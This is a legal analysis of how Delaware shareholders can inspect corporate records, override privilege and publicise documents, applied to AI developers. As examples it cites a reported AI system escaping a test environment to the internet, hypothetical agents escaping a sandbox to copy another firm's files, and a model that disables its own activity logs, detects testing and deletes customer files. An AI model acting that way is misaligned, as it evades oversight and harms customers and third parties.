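OpenAI has already had something close to a repeat. In September, about two months after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused training of its most capable models because another system had escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. A shareholder could ask what the board had done in between. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders had a similar argument. The company had promised better controls in a 2007 settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but congressional investigators found that in West Virginia it failed to keep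 up its early improvements.

Staff warnings would better support an inspection demand if they were more specific. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that AI labs are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Both know the technology, but neither statement describes what a board heard or decided. The former Nvidia employee described a particular meeting and named a senior executive who was there. A safety researcher who described a suppressed test result in similar detail could probably supply a credible basis even if no accident had happened.

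In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that models may detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder for the company to assess their safety. These warnings are far more specific than the stock passages in the Walmart case, but they are still weak evidence of wrongdoing because companies are supposed to tell investors about such problems. They would be stronger evidence if the company made more confident claims elsewhere. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Coleman and Lucien, 2026) argues that a documented gap between a company's claims about AI and its actual results can support an inspection even without a whistleblower. The paper covers companies that attribute layoffs to AI, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer's claims about safety.

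### A developer's own incident report

Suppose a listed developer publishes a report about a failed test. The developer's agents escaped from the test environment and copied some files from another company's computers, and nobody noticed for nine days. The developer then told the other company and fixed the weakness. Its share price barely moved after the report came out. A shareholder cites the report and asks for two years of board papers about the security of such tests.

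The shareholder can argue that the developer has admitted every fact that matters. The intrusion went unnoticed for nine days, long enough to reasonably suspect that nobody was responsible for watching. The shareholder doesn't have to prove mismanagement or show a financial loss. If the developer had told the public that it ran its tests in isolation, the report would also show that this was untrue.

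The developer can answer that the report describes a system that worked, since employees found the problem, fixed it and disclosed it publicly. As in the Pfizer case, nothing in the report concerns the directors. How much to spend on securing tests is a business decision, and disagreeing with it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The developer might add that an inspection would punish it for being honest, while a competitor that published nothing would avoid one.

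On these facts the developer probably has the better case, though only narrowly. The report shows that something failed, but gives little reason to think that anyone knowingly neglected a duty. The developer's honesty in publishing it helps less than it seems to, because publishing a report afterwards is almost no evidence of what the board did beforehand. A judge would probably find a credible basis if the report mentioned that engineers had flagged the weakness months earlier and managers had postponed the repair, or if the same thing happened again after the promised fix. Much would also depend on the trial judge, since the Delaware Supreme Court gives considerable deference to these findings.

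### Whether disclosure rules could make a disaster unnecessary

Incident reports required by the California and New York statutes could give shareholders evidence before a disaster happens. Because the reports are mandatory, they would also weaken the developer's argument about honesty. A missed reporting deadline would be even more useful to shareholders, because it would be a possible violation of law regardless of how much harm the incident caused.

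An incident report helps shareholders only if they learn of it, and a confidential report to a state agency may never reach them. Reporting rules also apply only after something has gone wrong, so a board that sees a worrying test result and approves the release anyway may have nothing to report. To question that decision, shareholders would need rules requiring developers to publish their test results and safety commitments, so that outsiders could compare the two.

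Someone would also have to pay for the request. A large pension fund might pay even after a minor incident, because it could use the documents to question the directors or oppose their re-election.

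## Which records can be inspected since Delaware's 2025 amendments

A shareholder who has shown a credible basis still has to argue with the company about which documents it must hand over. Section 220 used to give access to a company's "books and records" without defining them, so judges decided case by case how far an inspection could go beyond board minutes. The 2025 amendments replaced most of that discretion with a list of nine kinds of record. The list covers the main papers a board writes or receives, but leaves out the emails, memos and test results in which an AI developer's staff would probably first describe a danger.

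### When judges allowed emails

In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder, KT4, see emails about changes that Palantir, a data analysis company, had made to an agreement on investors' rights. Palantir had handled the changes informally, partly by email, so its formal records couldn't show what had happened. The court said a shareholder should get everything essential to the inspection's purpose and nothing beyond what is sufficient. A company that kept proper minutes could therefore expect to hand over little else.

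The court applied this rule in a case involving The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. A shareholder suspected that the company had moved its charter to another state to preserve chief executive Jeff Green's voting control. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recounts that a magistrate found a credible basis for this suspicion and ordered more formal board materials. The shareholder also wanted emails, and pointed out that the board had done some of its business by email. According to Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026), a case note by a Delaware law firm, the court refused in December 2025 because the board had kept regular minutes and so had not abandoned corporate formalities. Only "extreme and atypical circumstances" would justify looking at informal records.

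The court was applying the old law, under which boards that kept good minutes could already keep most of their emails private. The amendments therefore made less difference to those boards than the new wording suggests.

### The Amazon case

A dispute at Amazon also ended with the production of formal board materials, after three years of litigation. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roberta Ann K.W. Wong Leung Revocable Trust v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), the trust, an Amazon shareholder, sent its demand in October 2023 to investigate possible mismanagement behind Amazon's alleged anticompetitive practices. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs had all sued the company, and Italian regulators had fined it more than €1 billion. Amazon offered a targeted set of documents on condition that the trust use them only in Delaware litigation, but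 the trust refused and sued.

A magistrate ruled after a trial in May 2024 that the Wong Leung Revocable Trust could not inspect Amazon's records because it had no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. A vice chancellor upheld the result that October (Margolin and Goldman-Hunt, 2025, *Delaware Court of Chancery Denies a Section 220 Demand against Amazon*). Morris James' *Wong Leung Revocable Tr. v. Amazon.com* (2025) explains that the vice chancellor instead found the demand's purpose too broad, reading it as covering anticompetitive behaviour "anytime" and "anywhere".

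In July 2025 a three-member panel of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the lower court, which it thought had misread the demand. *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Amazon Sec 220 Suit Clarifies Credible Basis Standard* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that the panel found a credible basis in the alleged antitrust violations. The case then went back to the Court of Chancery, which was to decide what the trust could see and on what terms.

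In November 2025, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David ordered Amazon to produce certain board-level documents on antitrust compliance and investigations, but only for the United States and Italy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Books and Records Inquiry Limited in Scope by Chancery* (2025). The trust had asked for all of Europe. She also required the trust to accept the Delaware forum condition. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her ruling on 13 October 2026.

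Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Scope And Forum Restrictions On Section 220 Production* (2026) quotes the principle that formal board materials are "the starting point—and typically the ending point" of an inspection. The firm thinks the decision lends authority to the amendments. The decision does seem to point in the same general direction, but the justices affirmed summarily under the old statute, so they didn't interpret the new text.

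The trust won the right to inspect, but it got only a narrow set of board papers and had to accept the forum condition it had first refused. A shareholder of an AI developer who accepts the same condition can't use the documents to sue in California, even if the company and most of its witnesses are there.

### What the amended statute lists

The new rules govern demands made after 17 February 2025, according to Morris James. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same bill in *Rutledge v. Clearway* but did not rule on inspection. While that appeal was pending, Magistrate Wright of the Court of Chancery noted in *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc* (2025) that the challengers were attacking the bill's provisions on insiders' deals and its application to past events. *Moran* was the first ruling to interpret the inspection amendments.

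The Delaware Code now defines "books and records" as the following:

| Record | Time limit | Can a judge order a substitute if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | None | No |
| Bylaws | Current version | No |
| Minutes of shareholder meetings, and written consents | 3 years before the demand | Yes |
| Communications to shareholders generally | 3 years | No |
| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions | None | Yes |
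| Materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took | None | No |
| Annual financial statements | 3 years | Yes |
| Agreements that give particular shareholders certain control rights | None | No |
| Directors' and officers' independence questionnaires | None | Yes, if the company is listed on a national exchange |

Board minutes and materials matter most for AI safety. The statute sets no time limit on either, so a shareholder could ask for records of a 2023 discussion of a safety policy if it was relevant to a failure in 2026. A judge may still set one, as Wright did when he gave a shareholder three years of board papers.

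Some of the other categories could help too. An agreement that gives a large investor a veto over some of an AI developer's decisions might count as one that grants control rights. The questionnaires can reveal ties between directors and a founder, which a plaintiff needs to show demand futility. But "communications to shareholders generally" would not include a private safety briefing for the developer's biggest investor.

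The statute also covers a subsidiary's books and records if the parent has them or could get them through its control, with exceptions for agreements with outsiders and for subsidiaries that have a legal right to refuse. This matters for companies such as Alphabet, which do much of their AI research in subsidiaries. The provision doesn't widen the kinds of records a shareholder may see.

### How precise a demand must be

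A shareholder must make the demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to the purpose.

The statute doesn't define these phrases. Wright looked at how courts treat document requests in ordinary lawsuits and at other states' inspection laws, and concluded that reasonable particularity is not a high threshold. The company must be able to tell why the shareholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for. On that reading, a request for "everything about AI safety" would probably fail, but a request for the safety committee's minutes and presentations on one model, from the start of testing to its release, would probably pass.

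Wright also decided that "specifically related" did not change the old law, so each category of records must still be essential to the shareholder's purpose. He acknowledged that the words could support a looser test, since five years of accounts may relate to the value of shares even if three years would be enough to value them.

Mitchell (2026), in *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc*, refused to consider fifteen categories of documents that a shareholder had first named about two weeks before trial, because the company had not had a proper chance to respond. A shareholder who learns about an important safety report late in the case may therefore have to start again with a new demand.

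### When the company has no minutes

If certain records don't exist, a judge can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. This exception keeps part of the Palantir rule, so a board that makes decisions by email and keeps no minutes may still have to hand over the emails.

The exception doesn't extend to materials given to the board. Suppose managers brief directors orally, without slides, and the minutes say only that the board "received an update on model safety". A judge can't order a substitute for the minutes, because they exist, or for the missing slides, because the statute doesn't allow one.

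The leading ruling on this exception followed a default, so Wright took the plaintiff's allegations as true. The plaintiff, Robert Moran, had been chief executive of Unation, which runs a platform for finding local events, and was its largest outside shareholder. He alleged that the chairman had kept financial information from him even while Moran ran the company. After Moran resigned and sued for records, the chairman tried to answer the suit himself, but a company can't appear in the Court of Chancery without a lawyer, so Unation defaulted.

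Wright reasoned that a company that won't show its own chief executive its minutes and accounts may not have any. He defined a functional equivalent as a document that contains substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. Unation's tax returns, its share ownership table, and the documents supporting its valuations could together replace annual accounts but not minutes, because they wouldn't show what the board had discussed.

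This is weak authority, because nobody argued the company's side and Wright worried that a narrow order would reward companies for ignoring lawsuits. A court that heard from both sides might be less willing to infer that minutes were missing. The definition is sensible, though, and doesn't depend on the default.

### Compelling need

To see anything else, a shareholder must show a "compelling need" for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are "necessary and essential" to the purpose. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* quotes Wright's explanation that clear and convincing means "highly probable, reasonably certain, and free from serious doubt". A shareholder may therefore face Delaware's lowest burden of proof on whether wrongdoing is possible, but a very demanding one on whether a particular email is needed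 to investigate it.

Wright read "compelling need" to mean that the records are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and that the information isn't available elsewhere. He doubted that this added anything to "necessary and essential", which already meant much the same. Reed Smith reports that he also refused to read "specific records" as requiring shareholders to identify each document. That helps outsiders, who seldom know the title or date of an internal memo.

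Shareholders investigating wrongdoing have fared less well in contested cases. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Yingjun (Forest) Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), Senior Magistrate Selena Molina found no compelling need for records beyond the statutory list, and later refused requests for bank statements, wire confirmations and invoices. She also held that the shareholder had made his inspection pointless by filing a separate lawsuit first.

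The most relevant ruling so far concerns the sale of Dayforce, a payroll software company, to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told shareholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before the deal was signed. But the day after the announcement, its founder and chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!", and news articles quoted him saying "I'm going nowhere". Shareholders received 54 documents and then asked for informal messages that might show when he had agreed to stay.

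In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) found a credible basis to investigate and granted part of the request, but refused access to the messages about Ossip's job. She accepted that the minutes, presentations and public statements might not settle when or how his role was decided. But she found that they were enough to "frame" the question, and that the shareholders hadn't shown the messages were the only meaningful source of an answer. She held that earlier rulings granting access to emails, including the Palantir case, couldn't override the new burden of proof.

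This looks stricter than Wright's approach. Board minutes are unlikely to show that an executive discussed a job with a buyer behind the board's back. The Fresh Market shareholder got an email showing that the founder had already agreed to a deal with the buyer, but under Mitchell's reasoning the court might well have refused her that email. A narrower request might have done better with Mitchell, who objected partly to the breadth of the one before her. Mitchell's ruling is also only a magistrate's report, which a party can ask a vice chancellor to review.

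A week later Mitchell found that another shareholder had met the higher standard. Albert Richards wanted to value his shares in CNI Holdings, a private company whose most recent annual accounts covered 2024. His expert testified that the company's records were not enough for a reliable valuation, and Mitchell granted him more current financial information, if it existed. Shareholders can prove that they need a particular number for a valuation much more easily than they can prove that they need a message for an investigation, because nobody outside the company has read the message.

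### What a shareholder of an AI developer could see

Suppose a listed Delaware developer is preparing to release a new model. In March a researcher finds that the model sometimes switches off its own activity logs during tests. The researcher writes a memo about this to a vice president, who doesn't pass it on. In April the board's safety committee sees a slide deck and votes to recommend the release. The full board approves it in May and records the decision in its minutes. In June the directors receive a quarterly risk report but take no vote on it.

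In July the model deletes a customer's files after switching off the logs. A former employee tells a newspaper, giving names and dates, that managers had known about the problem. These facts probably give a shareholder a credible basis, and the shareholder asks for six kinds of record.

| Record | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the May release decision | Reachable | The statute lists board minutes |
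| Safety committee's slide deck | Reachable | The committee used it when it voted |
| June risk report | Arguable | The board received it but may have taken no action in connection with it |
| Chat messages | Arguable if they record a board decision that the minutes omit; otherwise out of reach | They might be a record of board action, or a substitute for missing minutes |
| Researcher's memo | Out of reach unless the shareholder can show compelling need | It never got to the board |
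| Raw evaluation results | Out of reach | They are neither board records nor an obvious substitute for one |

The risk report is the hardest record to classify. The statute covers materials sent to directors only if they were provided "in connection with actions taken". The company can argue that these words must exclude some materials, and that reading a report is not an action. The shareholder can reply that the directors decided to keep the model on the market, or relied on the report at their next vote. The shareholder's argument would be much stronger if the minutes showed a decision, such as postponing a repair until the autumn.

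The answer could affect a lot of safety information, including the anonymous employee reports that California's SB 53 requires directors to receive every quarter. If the directors read those reports and do nothing, the company has its best textual argument for withholding them, even though inaction after a warning is what an oversight plaintiff needs to show. A judge might read "actions" broadly because it would be odd if a board could make its papers harder to inspect by ignoring them. But the judge might also feel bound by the legislature's wording, "actions taken".

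If the directors had approved the release in a group chat and nobody had written minutes, the chat would be the best record of the decision, and a judge could probably order the company to produce it. Because the board did keep minutes here, a shareholder would have to show a compelling need to get messages in which two directors complain about the safety team. After the Dayforce ruling, a general wish to know what the directors really thought is unlikely to be enough.

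The shareholder has a better argument for inspecting the researcher's memo than for inspecting most informal records. The former employee has described it in detail, so the request can be specific. If the shareholder wants to investigate whether the vice president hid a danger from the board, the memo is pivotal, and the board's own papers can't contain it. The request might satisfy Wright's test. The company would answer that the slide deck and the newspaper story already frame the issue, and it would probably win under Mitchell's approach.

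The memo matters less if the shareholder wants to know only what the directors knew. A deck with no mention of the logs is evidence that the warning didn't reach the directors, though someone may have told them about it aloud. That evidence may help the directors more than the shareholder.

A demand for raw evaluation results is even harder to justify. The results may run to millions of lines, and few shareholders could say which ones they need. If managers had attached a table of results to the April deck, the shareholder could ask for the table as part of the committee's materials, but usually not for the data behind it. Directors have a wider right under Section 220 and may examine "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to their position as directors, so a director who doubted the deck could ask to see the test data.

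The amendments do not change discovery, so the shareholder might obtain the memo, the messages and the data if a suit survived a motion to dismiss. To survive that motion, the shareholder would have to rely on the minutes, the deck and whatever the former employee was willing to say.

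## When lawyers' advice can be withheld from shareholders

A shareholder who wins access to board minutes may find passages blacked out, because two rules usually let a company keep its lawyers' advice private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit, especially material that records a lawyer's thinking. A company's attorney-client privilege belongs to the company itself, so its managers normally decide whether to invoke it, even against shareholders who accuse them of wrongdoing.

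Neither rule protects the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court distinguished facts from communications with lawyers in 1981, in a case about Upjohn, a drug company whose lawyers had asked employees about payments to foreign officials. The government couldn't obtain the employees' answers to the lawyers, but it could question the employees about what they knew. Likewise, if an engineer emails a developer's lawyer for advice about a failed safety test, privilege may cover the email but not the fact that the test failed.

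That distinction helps a shareholder less in an inspection than in a lawsuit, because an inspection provides documents but no general right to question engineers. If a lawyer's summary is the only document that describes the failure, the shareholder may never learn of it.

A company can lose either protection by sharing the material. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that sharing it with any outsider generally ends privilege, while work-product protection ends only if it is shared with an adversary. Courts have already applied these rules to AI tools. In February 2026 one federal court ruled that neither protection covered documents a criminal defendant had produced with a public AI tool on his own initiative. Another court protected the AI queries of a woman representing herself, because the tool wasn't her adversary.

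### The Garner exception

The main exception for shareholders comes from a federal case about First American Life, an insurance company. Its shareholders alleged that managers had defrauded them and the company in a sale of the company's stock. They wanted to question a lawyer who had advised on the sale and had since become the company's president. The trial judge held that a company couldn't use privilege against its own shareholders in such a suit. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit rejected that rule in *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (Godbold, 1970), but also refused to give the company an absolute privilege.

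The reasoning starts from managers' duties. Managers take legal advice on behalf of the company, and ultimately of its shareholders, so they shouldn't automatically be able to hide it from shareholders who accuse them of betraying those interests. But the company and the public also have an interest in confidential advice. Shareholders must therefore show good cause, and a judge may consider:

- how many shareholders are asking, how much stock they own, and whether they are acting in good faith;
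- whether their claim is plausible on its face;
- whether they need the information and could get it elsewhere;
- whether the alleged conduct was criminal, merely illegal, or only doubtful;
- whether the advice concerned past or future actions;
- whether the advice is about the lawsuit itself;
- whether they can identify particular communications or are "blindly fishing";
- whether disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other information that the company has separate reasons to protect.

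The test's factors have no fixed weights. Delaware judges have relied heavily on whether the claim is plausible and whether the shareholder can get the information any other way. The size of the shareholding matters much less, because otherwise small investors could hardly ever use the exception.

The insurer's shareholders met the test when the case returned to a trial court. In *Garner v. Wolfinbarger*, Pittman (1972) cited testimony about payments arranged to win a state official's approval of the share offering. Several important witnesses had also refused to answer questions, invoking their right not to incriminate themselves. The lawyer had testified that he advised against the offering but wouldn't say whether he had objected to his firm's name appearing in the prospectus, and Pittman ordered him to answer.

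### Bribery allegations at Walmart

In April 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the head of Walmart's Mexican subsidiary had directed bribes to officials between 2002 and 2005 in return for zoning changes and quick permits. *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Indiana Electrical Workers Pension Trust Fund IBEW* (Holland, 2014) describes these events mainly through a pension fund's summary of that article, so the details are allegations.

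In September 2005 an executive in Mexico told Maritza Munich, general counsel of Walmart's international division, about the payments. Munich worked with an outside law firm on a plan for an independent investigation, but senior leaders in the United States rejected it in favour of a two-week inquiry by Walmart's own staff. That December, the inquiry's report found "reasonable suspicion to believe that Mexican and USA laws have been violated". Executives then criticised the investigators as too aggressive. In February 2006 Walmart's chief executive ordered new rules for internal investigations, which sent the case to the Mexican subsidiary's general counsel, one of its first targets. Munich objected and soon resigned. Within weeks the subsidiary's general counsel had cleared himself and his colleagues.

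The fund, which pays pensions to electrical workers in Indiana, asked for records in June 2012. Walmart produced over 3,000 documents, most of them heavily blacked out without explanation. The fund sued, and in 2013 Leo Strine, then Chancellor of the Court of Chancery, ordered Walmart to produce:

- documents from officers and more junior staff, whether or not the board had seen them;
- records covering seven years, with a search of backup tapes for two more people's data;
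- files of a former audit committee chairman, and of assistants to the people whose files Walmart had to search;
- any other relevant documents that the general counsel's office knew about;
- privileged documents and work product, which the fund had to keep confidential.

Walmart argued on appeal that the Delaware Supreme Court had never adopted the Garner exception, and that the exception shouldn't apply to inspections in any case. Holland rejected both arguments. The Court of Chancery had already applied the exception to inspections at least three times. In a 1998 case about DSC Communications, a shareholder wanted to know whether the board had wrongly refused his request that it sue. The judge reasoned that the shareholder was preparing for a derivative suit, which he would have to plead in detail, so it made sense to apply the good-cause test before he filed.

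The judge must decide whether a document is necessary and essential to the inspection before considering privilege. Holland called the exception "narrow, exacting, and intended to be very difficult to satisfy", but agreed that the fund had satisfied it. Walmart's own public statements suggested real concern about whether its conduct in Mexico was legal. Part of the alleged wrongdoing was how executives had handled the investigation. Lawyers were involved in that investigation throughout, so the fund had little chance of finding out what happened from documents they had not worked on.

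The Garner exception doesn't cover work product. Mintz's *What Does Delaware's Wal-Mart Decision Mean for the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2014) explains that Walmart had to hand over work product under a separate court rule. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, this part of the ruling concerned work product other than lawyers' opinions, which have stronger legal protection.

The fund won two years after its demand, but the earlier dismissal of a similar suit in Arkansas still barred the Delaware derivative suit, according to WSGR's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Opinion Affirming the Preclusive Effect* (2018).

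### How far the exception reaches now

Lawyers for companies doubted that many shareholders would repeat the fund's success. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Recognizes Garner Doctrine* (2014) suggested that the ruling might not extend to companies without Walmart's extraordinary public record, and Mintz expected little change in how companies run internal investigations. The success rate since then would be hard to calculate because judges often decide privilege disputes orally, as Strine did, and the parties settle others privately.

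Courts have ruled both for and against shareholders. The DSC shareholder got the privileged documents, which he needed to judge the board's refusal and couldn't get elsewhere. In 2011 a Hewlett-Packard shareholder asked for a report by outside lawyers on Mark Hurd, who had resigned as chief executive after a harassment complaint. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because the report wasn't essential to the shareholder's purpose, so it didn't decide whether the Garner exception applied. In 2017 the Court of Chancery turned down shareholders of Genworth Financial, an insurer, who wanted to see the company's legal advice about a derivative suit they were already pursuing. Critics cited by Pillsbury complain that courts apply the exception inconsistently.

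The 2025 amendments don't mention the exception, so it probably survives. But it now applies to far fewer documents, because the statutory list settles most of what a judge must decide before reaching privilege. Today, Walmart would not have to produce many of the officer-level documents it had to produce then unless the fund proved a compelling need for them. To get a company lawyer's email, a shareholder might now have to show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, a compelling need for that email, and good cause for overriding privilege.

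Shareholders may still be able to obtain legal advice recorded in board minutes and lawyers' presentations to the board in connection with a decision. Holland adopted the exception for full lawsuits as well, so a derivative plaintiff can use it in discovery.

### Safety work that passes through lawyers

Suppose the developer whose model switched off its activity logs and deleted a customer's files hires a law firm to find out what happened and advise on its liability. Privilege would probably cover the firm's report and its interviews with staff, and its notes may be protected as work product. A federal appeals court in Washington adopted what McGuireWoods (2014) calls a "company-friendly" standard for such investigations, under which privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes. Delaware's courts don't have to follow it. The system logs, the dates and the researcher's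 original memo existed before the lawyers arrived and don't become privileged when the firm collects them.

Good cause would be hard to show if the review was honest and the company's other records explain the accident. Shareholders would have a much better argument if the vice president who held back the memo had supervised the review or narrowed its scope, because the review would then be part of the suspected wrongdoing, as it was at Walmart. The statutory list would still be an obstacle, though a smaller one if the directors received the report before voting on what to do.

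Copying a lawyer on a safety memo usually protects very little of it. McGuireWoods lists rulings in which federal judges denied privilege for messages to or from in-house lawyers that neither sought nor contained legal advice. If the researcher's memo described the logging problem and then asked whether California law required a report, the company could black out the question and the lawyer's answer. The shareholder may have to take the company's word about what the hidden passage contains, unless a judge agrees to read it. The description of the problem would not be privileged, so the shareholder wouldn't need good cause to see it. The bigger obstacle is that the memo never reached the board, so it isn't on the list.

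Redacting legal advice could remove the most important passage in board minutes. The minutes might show a discussion of the developer's safety framework by the general counsel, a blacked-out paragraph, and then a vote to release the model. The shareholder can see that the directors asked for advice and what they decided, but an oversight claim may depend on whether the lawyer told them in the redacted passage that the release would break the law.

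This is probably the best candidate for the exception among ordinary safety records. The request concerns one passage from one meeting, the advice came before the decision, and no other document is likely to show what the directors heard. The shareholder would still need separate evidence that the release was illegal, such as a finding by California's attorney general that the developer had skipped a promised test. Without it, a judge could easily call the request a fishing expedition. If the directors defend the release by saying they relied on their lawyers, they generally can't keep the relevant advice secret.

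Hiring an independent evaluator through a law firm gives less certain protection. Privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer understand a technical matter in order to advise on it. It is less likely to cover a test that the developer needs anyway to decide whether to release a model. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for such work, and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer that uses the same evaluator for every major release, or quotes the results in a system card, would face the same problem.

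If privilege did apply, the shareholder might have a decent case on necessity, since outsiders can't repeat a test on a model the developer has withdrawn or changed. The developer could reply that the report contains trade secrets or dangerous details, for example about biological weapons. A judge could then remove the technical passages and leave the conclusions.

### Whether secrecy makes companies safer

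The usual argument for strong privilege is that people won't tell lawyers the truth if they expect an opponent to read it. Holland repeats the US Supreme Court's view that privilege encourages "full and frank communication" and so helps people obey the law. An AI company's lawyer can't object to an illegal release if engineers are afraid to describe the model's faults. Even a narrow exception may discourage engineers from speaking openly, particularly if courts apply it so unpredictably that nobody knows in advance which conversations will stay private.

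Walmart's history gives this argument some support, since a company lawyer pushed for a proper investigation. But privilege didn't make the executives listen to her. According to the fund, they knew about the evidence and the objections, and secrecy mainly kept both from the shareholders. Pittman thought a company shouldn't be able to use privilege to protect its officers and directors at its shareholders' expense. Batts (2020), in *Rethinking Attorney-Client Privilege*, similarly wants judges to justify their rulings more carefully when corporate officials invoke privilege.

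The concern that disclosure will make clients less candid with their lawyers is most convincing for advice about a decision the company hasn't made yet, because a lawyer who hears the truth then can still prevent harm. It is weaker for a review after an accident, because the company has to find out what went wrong whether or not the findings stay private. The Walmart fund won access largely because a suspect had taken over the investigation, so a developer can also reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping everyone involved in the accident away from the review.

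## How inspected documents become public

A shareholder can read company records that are on the statutory list and not withheld as privileged, but usually can't publish them. The company hands them over under a confidentiality agreement that typically lets only the shareholder, their lawyers and their advisers see them. Such documents usually become public when someone files part of them in court.

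### How long a shareholder must stay silent

The leading case arose from a business dispute between Alex Tiger and his partner in reviving Boast, a tennis clothing brand. In late 2014, Tiger demanded 22 categories of records from the company. Its first draft agreement would have barred him from using the records in any later lawsuit, and its second would have let him use them only in derivative suits. Tiger rejected the first draft, and the two sides never agreed on terms. A judicial officer of the Court of Chancery held that inspected records were presumptively confidential, and that these would stay confidential indefinitely unless Tiger sued, because he had shown no urgent reason for a time limit.

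In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both parts of that reasoning in *Tiger v. Boast Apparel, Inc.* A judge must instead weigh the shareholder's legitimate interest in speaking freely against the company's legitimate interest in secrecy. The Delaware Court of Chancery later summarised the decision as meaning that an indefinite restriction "should be the exception and not the rule". Tiger gained little, because the justices thought the order against him was reasonable on the facts. They also expected companies would often be able to justify some confidentiality for nonpublic records.

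In July 2019, James Rivest asked to see the accounts of Hauppauge Digital, an electronics company in which he owned shares. The company had lost its Nasdaq listing and stopped publishing its accounts. Its executives testified that two manufacturers had cut its credit after it last published its figures, and they suspected that Best Buy had dropped it for the same reason. The Court of Chancery found that the company's weak finances had caused the harm, not their publication, and that the executives wanted secrecy to keep up "a misleading impression about the Company's financial strength". It ordered the company to produce the accounts with no restrictions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in *Hauppauge Digital, Inc. v. James Rivest* (2023), four years after Rivest's first demand.

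An AI developer that wanted to hide a poor safety record for fear of losing customers would face the same objection. But old financial accounts are easier to release than board minutes about a product still on sale, so the developer's shareholders should expect to win less than Rivest did.

### What the 2025 amendments confirm

The Delaware Code now expressly allows reasonable limits on how shareholders use and share inspected records, and the redaction of unrelated passages. According to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025), courts generally allowed such terms already, and the forum condition in the Amazon case is one example. The new wording lets the company propose the terms first. But they must be reasonable and a judge can still change them, so the balancing test from Tiger's case probably still applies.

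The company may also insist on incorporation by reference, a condition that makes its records part of any later complaint. The company can then use those records to rebut the shareholder's claims early in the case (Mayer Brown, 2025). In 2017, the Court of Chancery approved such a condition, which covered even documents the complaint never mentioned (Law Journal Newsletters, *Chancery Approves Incorporation of Reference Condition in Section 220 Litigation*, 2017). In a 2023 case involving KKR Phorm Investors, the incorporated records showed that the plaintiff had no valid oversight claim, according to Morris James.

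The statute's wording may go further than that, because it covers "any information included in the corporation's books and records", not just what the shareholder received. Read literally, it would let a company answer a complaint with minutes it had never given the shareholder. A judge might well refuse to allow that, since the shareholder couldn't have addressed those minutes in the complaint without seeing them.

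### From a sealed complaint to a public one

Suppose the shareholder of the imaginary AI developer has received the slides its safety committee saw in April. According to one slide, testers had four days to examine the model instead of the planned three weeks. Another contains the exact wording of a prompt that makes the model help with a cyberattack. The shareholder decides to sue the directors and quotes both slides.

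Chancery Rule 5.1 then governs what the public can read. The court adopted it in 2012 to curb what Morris James calls perceived excesses in sealed filings. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Public Access to Documents Filed with the Court in Civil Actions*, filed papers are public except for information that meets four conditions:

- its owner keeps it confidential;
- it isn't publicly available elsewhere;
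- public access would cause a particularised harm;
- that harm outweighs the public's interest in the information.

A promise of secrecy doesn't meet this test by itself. The court has refused to keep a complaint sealed when the only reason for doing so was that a contract made its contents confidential, according to Mondaq's *Chancery Determines That Arbitration Filings Are Not Confidential Under Rule 5.1*. The shareholder still has to file the complaint under seal if they think the developer would call anything in it confidential.

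If the shareholder files on a Monday, they must send the developer a proposed public version by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The developer has until 3 p.m. on Thursday to mark more passages for redaction, and the shareholder files the public version on Friday. No judge reviews the redactions during that week. The developer's lawyers certify that they have followed the rule, and the shareholder must accept the developer's redactions unless the two sides agree on fewer, so the first public version will probably omit both slides.

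Later stages have different timetables:

| Stage | Who decides what the public sees | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibits to court papers | The filer and the company, once someone asks for a public version | The four conditions | About 11 days after the request |
| Challenge to redactions | A judge, if the company defends them | The company must persuade the judge that secrecy is warranted | Can start 10 days after filing; each side then has 5 days to respond; no deadline for the ruling |
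| Opinion | The judge | Mostly which facts the ruling needs | No fixed time |
| Trial | The judge | Open to the public unless the court orders otherwise | Often years after the first complaint |
| Settlement papers | The parties, then a judge if someone challenges sealing | The four conditions | About four months in the Meta case |
| Filings still sealed after the case ends | The court's clerk opens them unless a judge extends the seal | Evidence of harm that clearly outweighs the public interest | Three years after the case ends |

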